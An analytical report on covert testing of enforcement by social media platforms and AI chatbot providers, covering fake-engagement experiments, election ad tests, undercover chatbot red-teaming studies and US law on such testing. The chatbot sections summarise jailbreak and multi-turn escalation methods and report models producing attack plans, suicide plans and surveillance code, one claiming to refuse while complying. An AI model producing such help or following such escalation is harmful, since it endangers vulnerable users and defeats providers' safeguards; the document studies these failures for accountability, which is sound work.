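The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that NATO accredits but doesn't run, has tested social media this way since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the centre's sixth experiment, which ran from September to November 2025.

The researchers registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts. They kept the posts non-political, which limited any effect on public debate. They then paid ten commercial sellers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. The sellers' deliveries included 37,814 likes and 17,553 comments, and the researchers traced the activity to 30,011 fake accounts.

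This gave the researchers a known group of violators, which platforms' published ban totals lack, so they could calculate a removal rate. The accounts were also realistic because the researchers hadn't built them. Other customers were using the same accounts to promote cryptocurrency scams, businesses and political messages.

The researchers checked the purchased engagement after four weeks and the accounts after five:

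| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

The average removal rate for accounts was 50.4%, up from about 13% in 2024, 14% in 2022 and 20% in 2021. The 50.4% is the unweighted average of the seven platforms' rates, so the share of all 30,011 accounts that were removed may differ. It would be far lower if most of the accounts were on TikTok.

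Leaving out Bluesky, which was new to the experiment, only lowers the average to 49.7%, so adding it doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers also bought from more sellers than before, so some of the rise could come from sellers whose accounts were easier to catch.

Platforms that remove a fake account don't necessarily remove its likes and comments. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all of the fake accounts but left most of this engagement in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. The researchers checked the accounts a week later than the engagement, which may explain part of the gap, but on VKontakte they found engagement that was still there after the accounts behind it had been deleted.

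Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report the share of fake engagement still online on TikTok as 83.13% in their text but 68.13% in their table of results, and it is unclear which is correct. They group TikTok with Instagram among the weaker platforms, which fits the higher figure, but they also list it among the platforms that improved most, which fits the lower figure better. Both figures are an improvement on 2024, when 99.85% of the fake engagement remained.

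The study describes no comparison group of genuine accounts, so it can't show how many real users the platforms removed by mistake.

### Sign-up, price and speed

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also measured how hard it is to create a fake account. When they registered accounts by hand, Bluesky put up no obstacles. Facebook blocked new accounts, YouTube asked for additional phone verification, and TikTok temporarily restricted registration on mobile devices.

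Automated registration produced a different ranking. Bluesky and Facebook suspended the accounts immediately, X and Instagram required extra steps, and TikTok and YouTube resisted least. The researchers couldn't automate registration on VKontakte within the test. Bluesky was either the easiest platform to enter or one of the hardest, depending on the registration method.

The price of a fake account is an indirect measure of enforcement. A fake account on VKontakte cost about 72 euro cents, while one on Instagram cost less than a cent. The researchers treat a high price partly as a sign that the platform makes fake accounts hard to create. That is plausible, but buyers should also pay less for accounts that are likely to be removed. X accounts cost little more than a cent, although X removed 82% of the fake accounts in the test.

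The researchers interpreted slow delivery as another sign of resistance. In 2024 the sellers delivered about 96% of the orders within 72 hours, and in 2025 they delivered 76.5%. The platforms may have deleted more of the activity as it arrived, or the sellers may have slowed down to avoid attention.

In a separate test, the researchers ran paid advertisements from purchased accounts and ordered fake comments on them. After three days, the advertisements on Instagram had 340% of the comments ordered, compared with about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. TikTok removed the smallest share of fake accounts but had no fake comments on its advertisements. The seller may not have delivered the comments, so this doesn't prove good enforcement, but it is a reason to test each part of a service separately.

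The experiment's cost is unclear because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give the same total, €252, for the main purchases and for the advertising test. The itemised advertising costs, €130 for views and likes and €121 for comments, come to €251, so the €252 probably refers to that test. The researchers also mention paying the ten sellers about $230 in cryptocurrency, which may have covered the main purchases. Manipulation was clearly cheap, but these figures are not enough to calculate a reliable cost per fake like.

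### What happened after someone complained

Five weeks after the purchases, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms and checked them again five days later. Facebook had removed nearly a quarter, the highest share, while X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%.

The researchers could only report fake accounts that the platforms had not already removed. This may explain why these rates look strange beside the earlier results, in which X and VKontakte removed the most accounts on their own. The 4% left on VKontakte were probably the hardest to recognise, while the 61% left on Facebook presumably included many that were easier to spot. A fairer test would be to report a random half of the accounts on the first day and compare their survival with that of the other half.

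The researchers asked the platforms to comment on the findings, and only TikTok replied. It said it had dedicated teams and machine-learning models and monitored the market for fake accounts, and that its internal tracking confirmed that enforcement had improved. It attributed trends in manipulation to wider market forces and attackers' changing methods.

The researchers then shared a sample of the manipulated posts with TikTok, which removed the fake activity from them, but similar activity stayed on the posts that hadn't been shared. TikTok may have been trying to look good, or it may have just been handling a complaint as usual. Either way, a follow-up check of only the shared posts would have suggested that TikTok had solved the problem. Testers can avoid this mistake by withholding some of their examples, as in a patching test with unreported variants.

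The final scores had a similar weakness because the centre combines its measures into one score per platform. X's score fell slightly in 2025 even though X removed more fake accounts and engagement than before. The centre attributes the drop to poor transparency, little response to reports and a lack of progress in blocking new accounts. The 82% is a better measure of whether X catches fake accounts than the combined score.

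### Voice apps that broke the rules

An earlier series of tests examined certification, the review that Amazon and Google require before outside developers can publish apps for their voice assistants, Alexa and Google Assistant. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) deliberately submitted apps that broke the companies' rules, for instance by advertising to children or asking for personal information.

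Amazon certified all 234 apps submitted to it. It passed 193 (82%) on the first attempt and the other 41 after one or more resubmissions, although each app still broke a rule. Google certified 148 of 381 apps (39%). It passed 24% of the apps for children and 52% of the rest.

The reviewers were inconsistent. Amazon rejected one app twice, giving different reasons, then certified it on the third attempt with the forbidden content unchanged. An app will eventually pass a review like that by chance if developers can resubmit it freely.

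Amazon took no action against the developer, though doing so could have limited these attempts. The researchers submitted 20 apps from a single account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved them all that day. On other days it rejected several apps from one account without questioning the developer or restricting the account. An AI service has the same weakness if its model refuses individual requests but nobody notices that one customer keeps making them.

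The researchers removed the forbidden content once an app passed and deleted any personal data it had collected. Amazon told them it had added more checks. Google promised continual improvement, removed a problematic app the researchers had found in its store, and paid them a bounty.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, so it is hard to tell how much certification improved. In 2022 Young, Liao and colleagues, in *SkillDetective*, used an automated tool to examine apps already in the two stores, and found that 6,079 of 54,055 Alexa apps (11%) and 175 of 5,583 Google apps (3%) had at least one violation. These rates depend on how many rule-breaking apps developers submit as well as on how many the reviewers stop.

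*When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (Cheng et al., 2022) attributes much of the problem to how the assistants are built. An app's code runs on the developer's own server, so reviewers can't inspect it, and the developer can change it after approval without another review. Certification, like an identity check at sign-up, therefore can't establish what someone will do later.

### Bots on eight platforms

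Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, tried to run one automated account on each of eight platforms. A program logged in and published a harmless post, usually just the word "test", with text or images from OpenAI's models. The researchers checked the accounts regularly from 10 June to 31 July 2024. They concluded that all eight platforms had failed to detect and prevent the bots.

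That conclusion is too strong. The researchers kept trying until an account lasted, so any platform that missed even an occasional bot would eventually have failed. It would be more accurate to say that Facebook and Instagram each suspended three bots before a fourth survived, while X, LinkedIn, TikTok and Mastodon took no action against the first. Each Instagram suspension also cut off the linked Threads account.

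On Reddit the bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had created, where it broke no rule, so its survival is not evidence about enforcement. On the other platforms the violation was mild. A one-word post gives moderators little reason to look at an account, and they cannot tell from the word "test" that an AI model produced it. Radivojevic and colleagues acknowledge this. They avoided harmful posts and contact with other users for ethical and legal reasons.

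The suspensions on Facebook and Instagram are arguably the more useful finding. The researchers suspect that the bots' login patterns led to their detection. If so, Meta's systems identified the accounts by their behavior, without relying on what they posted. The same team was also able to return after three suspensions, although one success on each platform is too little data to estimate a re-entry rate.

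In the NATO centre's 2025 experiment, Facebook again stopped automated accounts early, and X, which had ignored the single bot in 2024, removed most of the fake accounts. But those accounts were selling engagement in bulk, which is much more conspicuous than one post, so the result doesn't show that X had become better at catching an inconspicuous bot.

### Forbidden advertisements

Global Witness, a non-profit organisation that investigates corporate abuses, has repeatedly submitted advertisements containing false information about elections, such as a wrong date or an invalid way to vote. It schedules them for a later date and withdraws them after the platform's review, so the public never sees them. The numbers of advertisements approved were:

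| Test | TikTok | Facebook | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | Not tested | All | All | Not tested |
| US, October 2022 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20, then 7 of 20 | None of 20 | Not tested |
| Ireland, May 2024 | 16 of 16 | Not tested | 2 of 16 | None of 16 |
| UK, 2024 | None | Not tested | None | Not tested |
| US, October 2024 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | None of 8 | Not tested |

In 2022, YouTube rejected every test advertisement in the US while approving similar ones in Brazil at the same time, according to *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S.*, a summary by Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University team that worked on the US test. A company that enforces its rules well in its home market may therefore do badly elsewhere, and an AI provider's enforcement could similarly vary by language.

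Rejecting an advertisement is also different from acting against the advertiser. In the 2022 American test, YouTube banned the researchers' channel but left their Google Ads account active. Facebook suspended one of their three accounts, and only after they had deleted that account's advertisements. TikTok left their account open until the researchers revealed the test. In Ireland, by contrast, X barred the account from advertising.

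Meta, which owns Facebook, objected in 2022 that the sample was very small and unrepresentative, and in 2024 called the latest test "extremely limited in scope", according to Citydesk. This is a fair objection to any precise failure rate. If the eight advertisements were independent, one approval would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 53%. The objection is weaker for the results from Brazil, where Facebook at first approved every advertisement in the test.

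TikTok told Global Witness that its software had correctly flagged all 16 advertisements in the Irish test as possible violations and sent them for additional review, where one moderator approved them all by mistake. TikTok retrained the moderator and changed its procedure. Outsiders can't verify this account, but if it is true, all 16 approvals came from a single human error made after detection. More advertisements in the same batch would then have added almost no information, whereas a few submitted over several weeks might have reached different moderators.

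Later results suggest some improvement. TikTok and YouTube rejected the prohibited advertisements in a Global Witness (2024) test before the British general election. By October TikTok was approving some again, though it bans all political advertising. Newsday (2024) reports that Global Witness nevertheless saw progress since 2022, especially at Facebook.

TikTok told Fortune (2024) that the four advertisements had passed only the first stage of moderation and never ran. Because Global Witness withdraws its advertisements, its main tests can't show whether a platform would catch a violation later. To test the later stage, it had let one harmless political message, "It's an election year!", go live on TikTok during the Irish test. The message broke TikTok's ban and appeared more than 12,000 times in under an hour. This shows that TikTok's enforcement also has a gap after publication, although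 one mild message isn't enough to measure its size.

### Which measures work when violations are private

Anyone can look up whether a fake social media account still exists and whether its comments are still online. Only the customer and the provider can see a conversation with a chatbot, so some of these measures have no direct equivalent:

| Measure on a platform | Nearest equivalent on an AI service | How well it carries over |
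|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to creating an account | The same | Well |
| Share of fake accounts removed | Share of testers' violating accounts banned | Only for accounts the testers run |
| Fake engagement removed | None | The provider can't take back an answer |
| Price of a fake account | Price of resold or replacement access | Partly, since stolen accounts are also cheap |
| Response to reports of fake accounts | Response to a reported jailbreak | Partly, since strangers can't see violations to report |
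| Approval of apps and advertisements | Refusals and live classifiers | Well |

Late enforcement is also less useful on an AI service. A platform that deletes a fake comment after a week still protects everyone who would have read it later, but a chatbot's user already has the answer. The NATO centre's main measure, a removal rate after five weeks, would therefore be of little use for judging an AI provider.

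Privacy also limits the sample. The centre could follow 30,011 accounts because their activity was public and other people ran them. The 28 accounts that the researchers registered themselves are the closest parallel to an AI test. About two months into the experiment, Bluesky had removed all of the researchers' four accounts on its platform, and X had removed two of four. Both platforms cited inauthentic behaviour.

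Testing four accounts per platform shows very little about how often a platform removes accounts. Even if a platform removed none of the four, its chance of removing an account could be as high as 53%, assuming the accounts were independent. Testers of an AI service would have to run and pay for every additional account themselves. Buying access from resellers would be quicker, but some of those accounts might be stolen, and a ban could lock out their owners.

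## What have undercover tests of AI services found?

Journalists, campaigners, academics, government investigators and at least one competitor have tested AI services without warning the provider. Most were checking whether the model would give a dangerous answer, and it often did. They recorded much less about what happened to the accounts they used.

### An early ban at Midjourney

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of scenes and characters from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results. He continued with a new account, and Midjourney banned him again when he reported more results.

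This small test covered both a ban and a return, which much larger tests have not done. But it doesn't show that Midjourney's monitoring worked, because Southen had already published his findings and the company could have learned about him from his posts. Testers who want to measure detection have to withhold their findings until they have finished with their accounts.

### Accounts that posed as 13-year-olds

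The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a campaign group that researches online harm. For *Fake Friend* (2025), it set up three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds. One persona was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted alcohol and drugs to impress his friends. The researchers worked from a list of 20 questions over two hours of conversation, and 43% of their prompts led to harmful answers, according to slides by Kaun (2026), the group's head of public affairs.

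In CCDH's test, the first harmful answer came after two minutes for two of the personas and after 20 minutes for the third. ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan after 65 minutes. If OpenAI had stepped in after an hour, it would have been in time to prevent the plan but too late to prevent the first harmful answer in any of the conversations.

A ban might not have been the right response, because a suicidal child mainly needs help. A better test of enforcement would be whether OpenAI applied stricter settings, alerted a parent or had someone review the conversation. Neither Kaun's slides nor the notes of her briefing, Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), mention a ban or any of these steps. OpenAI may still have flagged the accounts without telling their users.

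CCDH later put the same questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as safer. Of its answers, 53% were harmful, compared with 43% for the older model. The slides don't give the number of answers behind either percentage, so the increase could be due to chance.

**Plans for violence.** In November and December 2025, researchers from CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The researchers collected 720 responses. Their prompts included warning signs such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

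The ten services gave practical help in about 75% of their responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each service gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged it in about 5% on average.

Snapchat's My AI, which Gizmodo describes as a wrapper around ChatGPT, was one of the two services that usually refused. ChatGPT itself was among the eight that usually helped. If Gizmodo's description is right, the difference may come from safeguards Snapchat added or from the version of the model it used.

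OpenAI said the study was flawed. One reasonable criticism is that some of the help, such as the campus maps ChatGPT offered, was information anyone can find. A map alone adds little to an attacker's abilities. But when a user hints at hating a group and then asks for a map of its building, the provider has reason to look at the account, even if the map is public. The study would have been more informative if it had recorded whether any provider looked at the accounts.

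CCDH's summary of the study cites the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose account OpenAI had banned without telling the police. That was a failure of enforcement, which the study didn't measure. Neither the summary nor Engadget's article mentions any test account being warned, flagged or banned.

The personas' age could have provided a second test. According to Steel and colleagues' review of the companies' policies, Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18 and asks for proof of age if it detects signs that someone is younger. A user who seemed to be 13 should have prompted that check. It's unclear from the summary and the article whether one did, or what age the researchers declared when they signed up for Claude.

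**Meta's chatbots.** In a Wall Street Journal test, both Meta's official assistant and user-created characters engaged in sexual role-play with accounts labelled as underage, according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Exposed* (2025). Meta called the test "manipulative and unrepresentative" and said it had made such conversations harder to provoke.

The Journal also gave Meta evidence about one sexualised character, which was still available two months later, according to TechSpot. Meta's objection doesn't apply to this finding, because the company knew about the character, however unusual the conversation that exposed it. One case can't show how often Meta acts on reports, but the Journal observed enforcement directly by checking again later.

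### Meta's test of three rivals

Meta has also covertly tested other companies' services. In June 2026, WIRED exposed a project in which hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Meta's contractor Covalen ran the project under the internal name "Cannes". None of the companies behind these services had agreed to it.

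Contractors paid by Meta created accounts on rival AI chatbots with birth dates that made the users under 18. They sent the chatbots prompts and images and copied the replies into spreadsheets. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025, and the project was still active on 21 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*.

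WIRED examined one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. Others covered drugs, profanity and racial slurs. Many were written as if by a child in crisis, such as a girl who wanted to hide her bulimia from her parents. The images included pills, knives and nooses.

Meta didn't deny the project. A spokesperson called this kind of testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make chatbots suitable for young people, and said Meta doesn't use tests of competitors to train its own models. A Covalen document described the work as safety benchmarking that produced data for "model comparison and compliance". But The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* notes that the documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with the results.

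Some of the workers were uneasy. One told WIRED that colleagues feared they might generate or store child sexual abuse material if a chatbot answered certain prompts. Another wondered whether Meta was secretly collecting rivals' output to improve its own products. A third said people on the project were "completely gobsmacked" by what they had to send, and recalled wondering whether they would get into trouble. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the material didn't amount to soliciting abuse images or illegal obscenity.

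Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, also reviewed a sample. She told WIRED that a months-long project using accounts "masquerading as children" went beyond what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. She saw a risk of companies using safety as a cover for anticompetitive behaviour. Mint reports that she also said the project differed from known safety benchmarks in its scale, its secrecy and Meta's failure to tell its rivals.

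Character.AI said it had not authorised the testing and that the conduct violated its terms. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google had not approved the testing either, but said it had too little information to decide whether the activity broke its terms. It added that Gemini's answers to the sample prompts appeared to follow its safety policies.

These replies address permission and the chatbots' answers, but not whether the three companies had noticed the accounts. A provider could have flagged or banned dozens of them as ordinary users' accounts without suspecting that Meta was behind them. The articles in Mint, The Next Web and The Decoder don't mention any bans, but that is weak evidence that there were none.

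The number of accounts is also unknown. One outlet reported "18 dummy accounts", apparently misreading "under-18". The number matters for judging enforcement. If 18 accounts had sent 45,000 prompts, they would have averaged 2,500 each, and it would be remarkable if no provider had noticed. The average would drop to 150 if 300 contractors had used one account each, and that could easily look like an ordinary teenager's use.

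Many of these prompts should not have led to a ban. A child who reports that a classmate has a gun is asking for help, and the provider should respond to the emergency, which might mean human review or a call to the police. The project could have been a large test of how three companies handle children in danger, but the public knows about only some of the prompts and answers.

Records that could show how the companies responded may still exist. According to The Next Web, WIRED saw a separate spreadsheet of the fake profiles, including their names and login details. With that list, OpenAI, Google and Character.AI could check when they first flagged each account, whether a person reviewed it and whether it lost access. If the companies published the results, which might embarrass them, this test that nobody agreed to would become the largest known measurement of enforcement by AI services.

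### Attack plans in under 12 hours

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which it selected because they were the four most used generative AI platforms as of April. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned each platform to one of them.

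All four platforms produced plans that GAO described as verified and feasible, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), an article based on GAO's summary. The plans included specific targets, times and methods, and each platform took less than 12 hours. Gliha and Freeman note in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) that the investigators bypassed the platforms' safeguards.

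Company officials generally told GAO that they would continue to improve safety. Senator Maggie Hassan warned that bad actors could misuse AI, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

The summary identifies the platforms only by letters, so readers can't match a result to a company. Each platform faced only one scenario, so the design wouldn't support a ranking anyway. The result is still important because the test covered the four services that most people used, rather than a sample picked to represent a larger group, and none of them prevented a plan.

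This coverage leaves unclear whether any platform flagged or banned the investigators. If the 12 hours fell within a single day, a ban the next morning would have come too late to stop the plan, but a flag might still have let the provider warn the police.

### Requests for surveillance tools

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested a different kind of misuse, surveillance, through ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. The study used 110 prompts about tasks such as identifying individuals, planning covert monitoring and writing surveillance software. Half were direct requests and half used jailbreaks.

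ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 direct prompts (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreak prompts (73%). The two sets covered different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the jailbreaks' effect. Hussain developed the prompts by trying them on ChatGPT and adjusting them, and warns that the rates apply only to this set of prompts, not to surveillance requests in general.

Reading every answer by hand showed that ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing and then supplied detailed instructions or working code anyway. A program that looks only for words of refusal would record these answers as safe.

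The study repeated each direct prompt that had failed with a jailbreak added, for a total of 22 repeats and at least 132 requests, not counting the pilot. If they all came from one account, they would be a fairly conspicuous series of violations. But the results concern ChatGPT's answers, and it is unclear whether OpenAI took any action over the requests.

OpenAI does ban people for this kind of use. Hussain cites a February 2025 case in which the company banned accounts linked to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights protests. The model had helped these users until OpenAI removed them, so a study of refusals alone would have found the model's failure to refuse but missed the ban.

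### The McGill audit's 240 app conversations

The audit of four chatbots by Steel and colleagues at McGill University contains the clearest record of action against academic testers' accounts. The headline result is that 145 of 420 attacks (35%) succeeded. But 180 of those attacks went through an API, and only 240 went through the apps that ordinary customers use. Working back from the results for each product gives the following figures for the apps:

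| App | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| Claude | 4 of 60 | 7% |
| Meta AI | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| All four | 70 of 240 | 29% |

The API attacks succeeded in 75 of 180 cases (42%), so 35% is somewhat too high as a failure rate for consumer chatbots.

The researchers used free accounts and a program that operated the website as a logged-in user would. In each conversation, an attacking model had up to 20 turns to move from a harmless topic to a forbidden one. The forbidden topics included self-harm, incitement to violence and terrorism.

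The audit reports only one kind of action against accounts, a 24-hour lockout by Meta AI. The lockout often followed a harmless message, so it is weak evidence that Meta had recognised an attacker. It was also too short to count as a loss of access in the scam example.

Steel and colleagues refer to "our free consumer account" when they describe which models ChatGPT and Gemini served them, which suggests that they used a single account on each service for all 60 valid conversations. Only about 58% of all attempted attacks were valid, so they may have made around 100 attempts from each account. If an account kept its access after that many attempts, it would be a striking example of weak enforcement.

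The audit doesn't establish that one account on each service survived. It doesn't mention any bans, but it doesn't state that every account survived either, and elsewhere it refers to "fresh accounts" in the plural. Even if one account per service did survive, that would be only one observation per provider, and a provider that bans 95% of such accounts would still miss one in 20.

The audit also shows how quickly results can become outdated. Meta AI helped in 97% of responses when CCDH tested it in late 2025, but only 5% of McGill's attacks on it succeeded in May and June 2026. Between the two tests, Meta said in response to CCDH's study that it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", according to TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*.

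Meta AI probably did improve, given the size of the change, but the two tests differ too much to show by how much. CCDH counted practical help with planning violence, whereas McGill counted only full compliance and included other topics, such as bullying and hatred. Meta AI's frequent blocks on harmless messages suggest that part of the improvement came from refusing to talk at all.

### What happened to the accounts

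These tests together involved tens of thousands of requests, but they provide very few observations of enforcement:

| Test | Testers' accounts | Reported period or length | Known action against the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Southen, Midjourney | One tester's account, then a new one | Unknown | Two bans, with a return in between |
| Wall Street Journal, Meta's chatbots | Included accounts labelled as underage | Unknown | None known |
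| CCDH, *Fake Friend* | Three, aged 13 | Two hours of conversation | None known |
| CCDH and CNN, ten chatbots | Several, aged 13 | November to December 2025 | None known |
| Meta and Covalen, three rivals | Unknown number, under 18 | At least August 2025 to April 2026 | None known |
| GAO, four platforms | Unknown | Under 12 hours per platform | None known |
| Hussain, ChatGPT | Unknown | March to May 2026 | None known |
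| Steel and colleagues, four apps | New and free | May to June 2026 | 24-hour lockouts by Meta AI |

"None known" does not rule out silent flags, or bans that came after the testers had stopped using an account. For most of the tests, it is also unclear whether anyone paid for access, so they offer little evidence of how providers treat paying customers.

It makes sense for these tests to emphasize refusals, because a harmful answer is visible immediately, makes a convincing screenshot and is often what the public most needs to know about. Parents who want to know whether a chatbot will give their child dangerous advice learn more from *Fake Friend* than from a ban rate. But the same results don't show how well a company's whole enforcement system works.

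Claude, for example, refused most requests in both the CCDH and McGill tests, while Gemini did badly in the McGill test. But Google might have flagged the account after the first conversation, so ranking the companies by bans could give quite a different order from ranking them by refusals.

### How little a two-hour session can show

A short test would probably miss a ban even if the provider enforced its rules well. Suppose a provider eventually bans every violating account, after an average of three days, and the chance of a ban is the same in every hour. The probability that an account has lost access within t hours of its first violation is

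P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/72)

The chance that an account has been banned within two hours is about 2.7%. Researchers who watched three accounts for two hours each would have a 92% chance of seeing no bans, even though this provider eventually bans everyone.

The real chance could be even lower, because a ban that depends on human review is unlikely in the first few hours, though an automated rule could act much faster. If a session ends after two hours, testers will see a later ban only if they return to the account.

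If the researchers kept the same three accounts and checked them after three days, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one ban. They would only need to log in to see whether each account still worked, not send more harmful requests, since the provider could ban an account for the earlier ones.

Some of the testers could have checked whether their accounts still worked later, with almost no extra work. CCDH and CNN had accounts on ten services. Checking them after a day, a week and a month would have given a rough comparison of how the providers treated people who asked for help with violence. Covalen's contractors may already have had this information, if they noted which accounts stopped working over the months of the project.

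The checks would have to come before publication, because a provider that reads about a test may search for the accounts and close them, as Midjourney may have done with Southen's. A ban at that stage would not show that the provider's monitoring had found the account.

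## Is it lawful to test without the provider's permission?

When WIRED revealed Meta's covert tests of rival chatbots, Character.AI replied that the tests had violated its terms of service. A company can sue for breach of contract over such a violation, but outside testers face other legal problems too. Computer-misuse laws forbid unauthorised access. Lying to get an account may fall under laws on fraud and false identity. Some material is illegal to request or possess, almost regardless of the reason.

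Resolving one of these four legal risks doesn't resolve the others. A provider's permission removes the breach of contract and usually the unauthorised access, but no company can permit a customer to break a law on terrorist material. A prosecutor's promise not to charge researchers can't stop a provider from suing those researchers. A tester who pays with their own card hasn't stolen anything, but may still have broken the provider's terms by giving a false name.

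No court appears to have ruled on a covert test of an AI provider's enforcement system, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other websites.

### What the providers' terms forbid

OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to The Next Web. Since 2024, Google's general terms have treated jailbreaking as abuse unless it is part of one of Google's own testing programmes. They also treat creating fake accounts as a deceptive use. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 requires the company's authorisation for jailbreaking, and forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts or using a different account to get round a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to give accurate information when they register.

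The scam test described earlier would have to break several of these rules, because a provider can only enforce its rules against an account that violates them. Testers can still avoid unnecessary breaches, such as giving a false name, and should keep a dated copy of the terms they accepted, since providers revise them often.

The usual penalty is a ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They described OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax" and Midjourney as the company that suspended researchers most. Losing an account can also interrupt a researcher's other work, so a ban may do much more harm than the loss of a month's subscription.

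### When does breaking the terms become a crime in the US?

The main American computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and allows victims to sue. For years, courts disagreed on whether breaking a website's terms violated the CFAA. If it did, lying about your age on a dating site could have been a federal crime.

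Christian Sandvig, whose team compared the five designs for auditing algorithms, challenged the CFAA in court with other researchers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), two of them still planned to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring websites to look for discrimination, although the sites' terms forbade false information. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, so it dismissed the case as moot. The ruling helps anyone who tests under an invented name, but it doesn't bind other courts.

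The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled that people exceed their access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files or databases. Using a permitted part for a bad reason doesn't count. The court described the test as whether the gates are up or down, but didn't decide whether a written rule can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

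A customer who logs in and asks a chatbot for a scam message is using a part of the service open to every customer, so the CFAA probably doesn't apply. A jailbreak is harder to classify. A provider could argue that its safeguards are a gate that the jailbreak got past. A tester could answer that the safeguards control what the model writes, not which files or accounts a customer can reach. Providers have already compared adversarial prompts to hacking. Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's response to the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

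The third important case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that this probably didn't violate the CFAA because anyone could view the pages without logging in. But later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and through its contractors' use of fake accounts. The companies settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. hiQ also accepted that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability for hiQ's use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. A settlement sets no precedent, but chatbot accounts are more like those pages than like public profiles.

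Trying to return after a ban is probably the riskiest step under the CFAA. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled that breaking a website's terms wasn't enough for liability, but that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A ban notice could have a similar effect, since it tells the user that the provider has withdrawn permission. Measuring the re-entry rate can therefore be much riskier legally than measuring the time to ban, which is fairly safe. A provider that wants outsiders to study re-entry would need to permit one return attempt in advance.

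### Does the Justice Department's policy protect misuse testing?

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must aim to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", avoid harm to the public, and mainly serve security or safety.

Whether an enforcement test qualifies depends on what counts as a vulnerability. A jailbreak probably counts. Taking three weeks to ban a fraudster is also a weakness, but a prosecutor could call it poor customer management rather than a vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues had to extend the department's definition to cover research on any behaviour that a usage policy forbids, which suggests that the original doesn't clearly cover such research.

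Using a false name is less of a concern. Under the same policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites doesn't by itself justify federal charges. The policy doesn't mention chatbots, but it would be odd to treat a fictional chatbot account more severely than a fictional account on a rental website.

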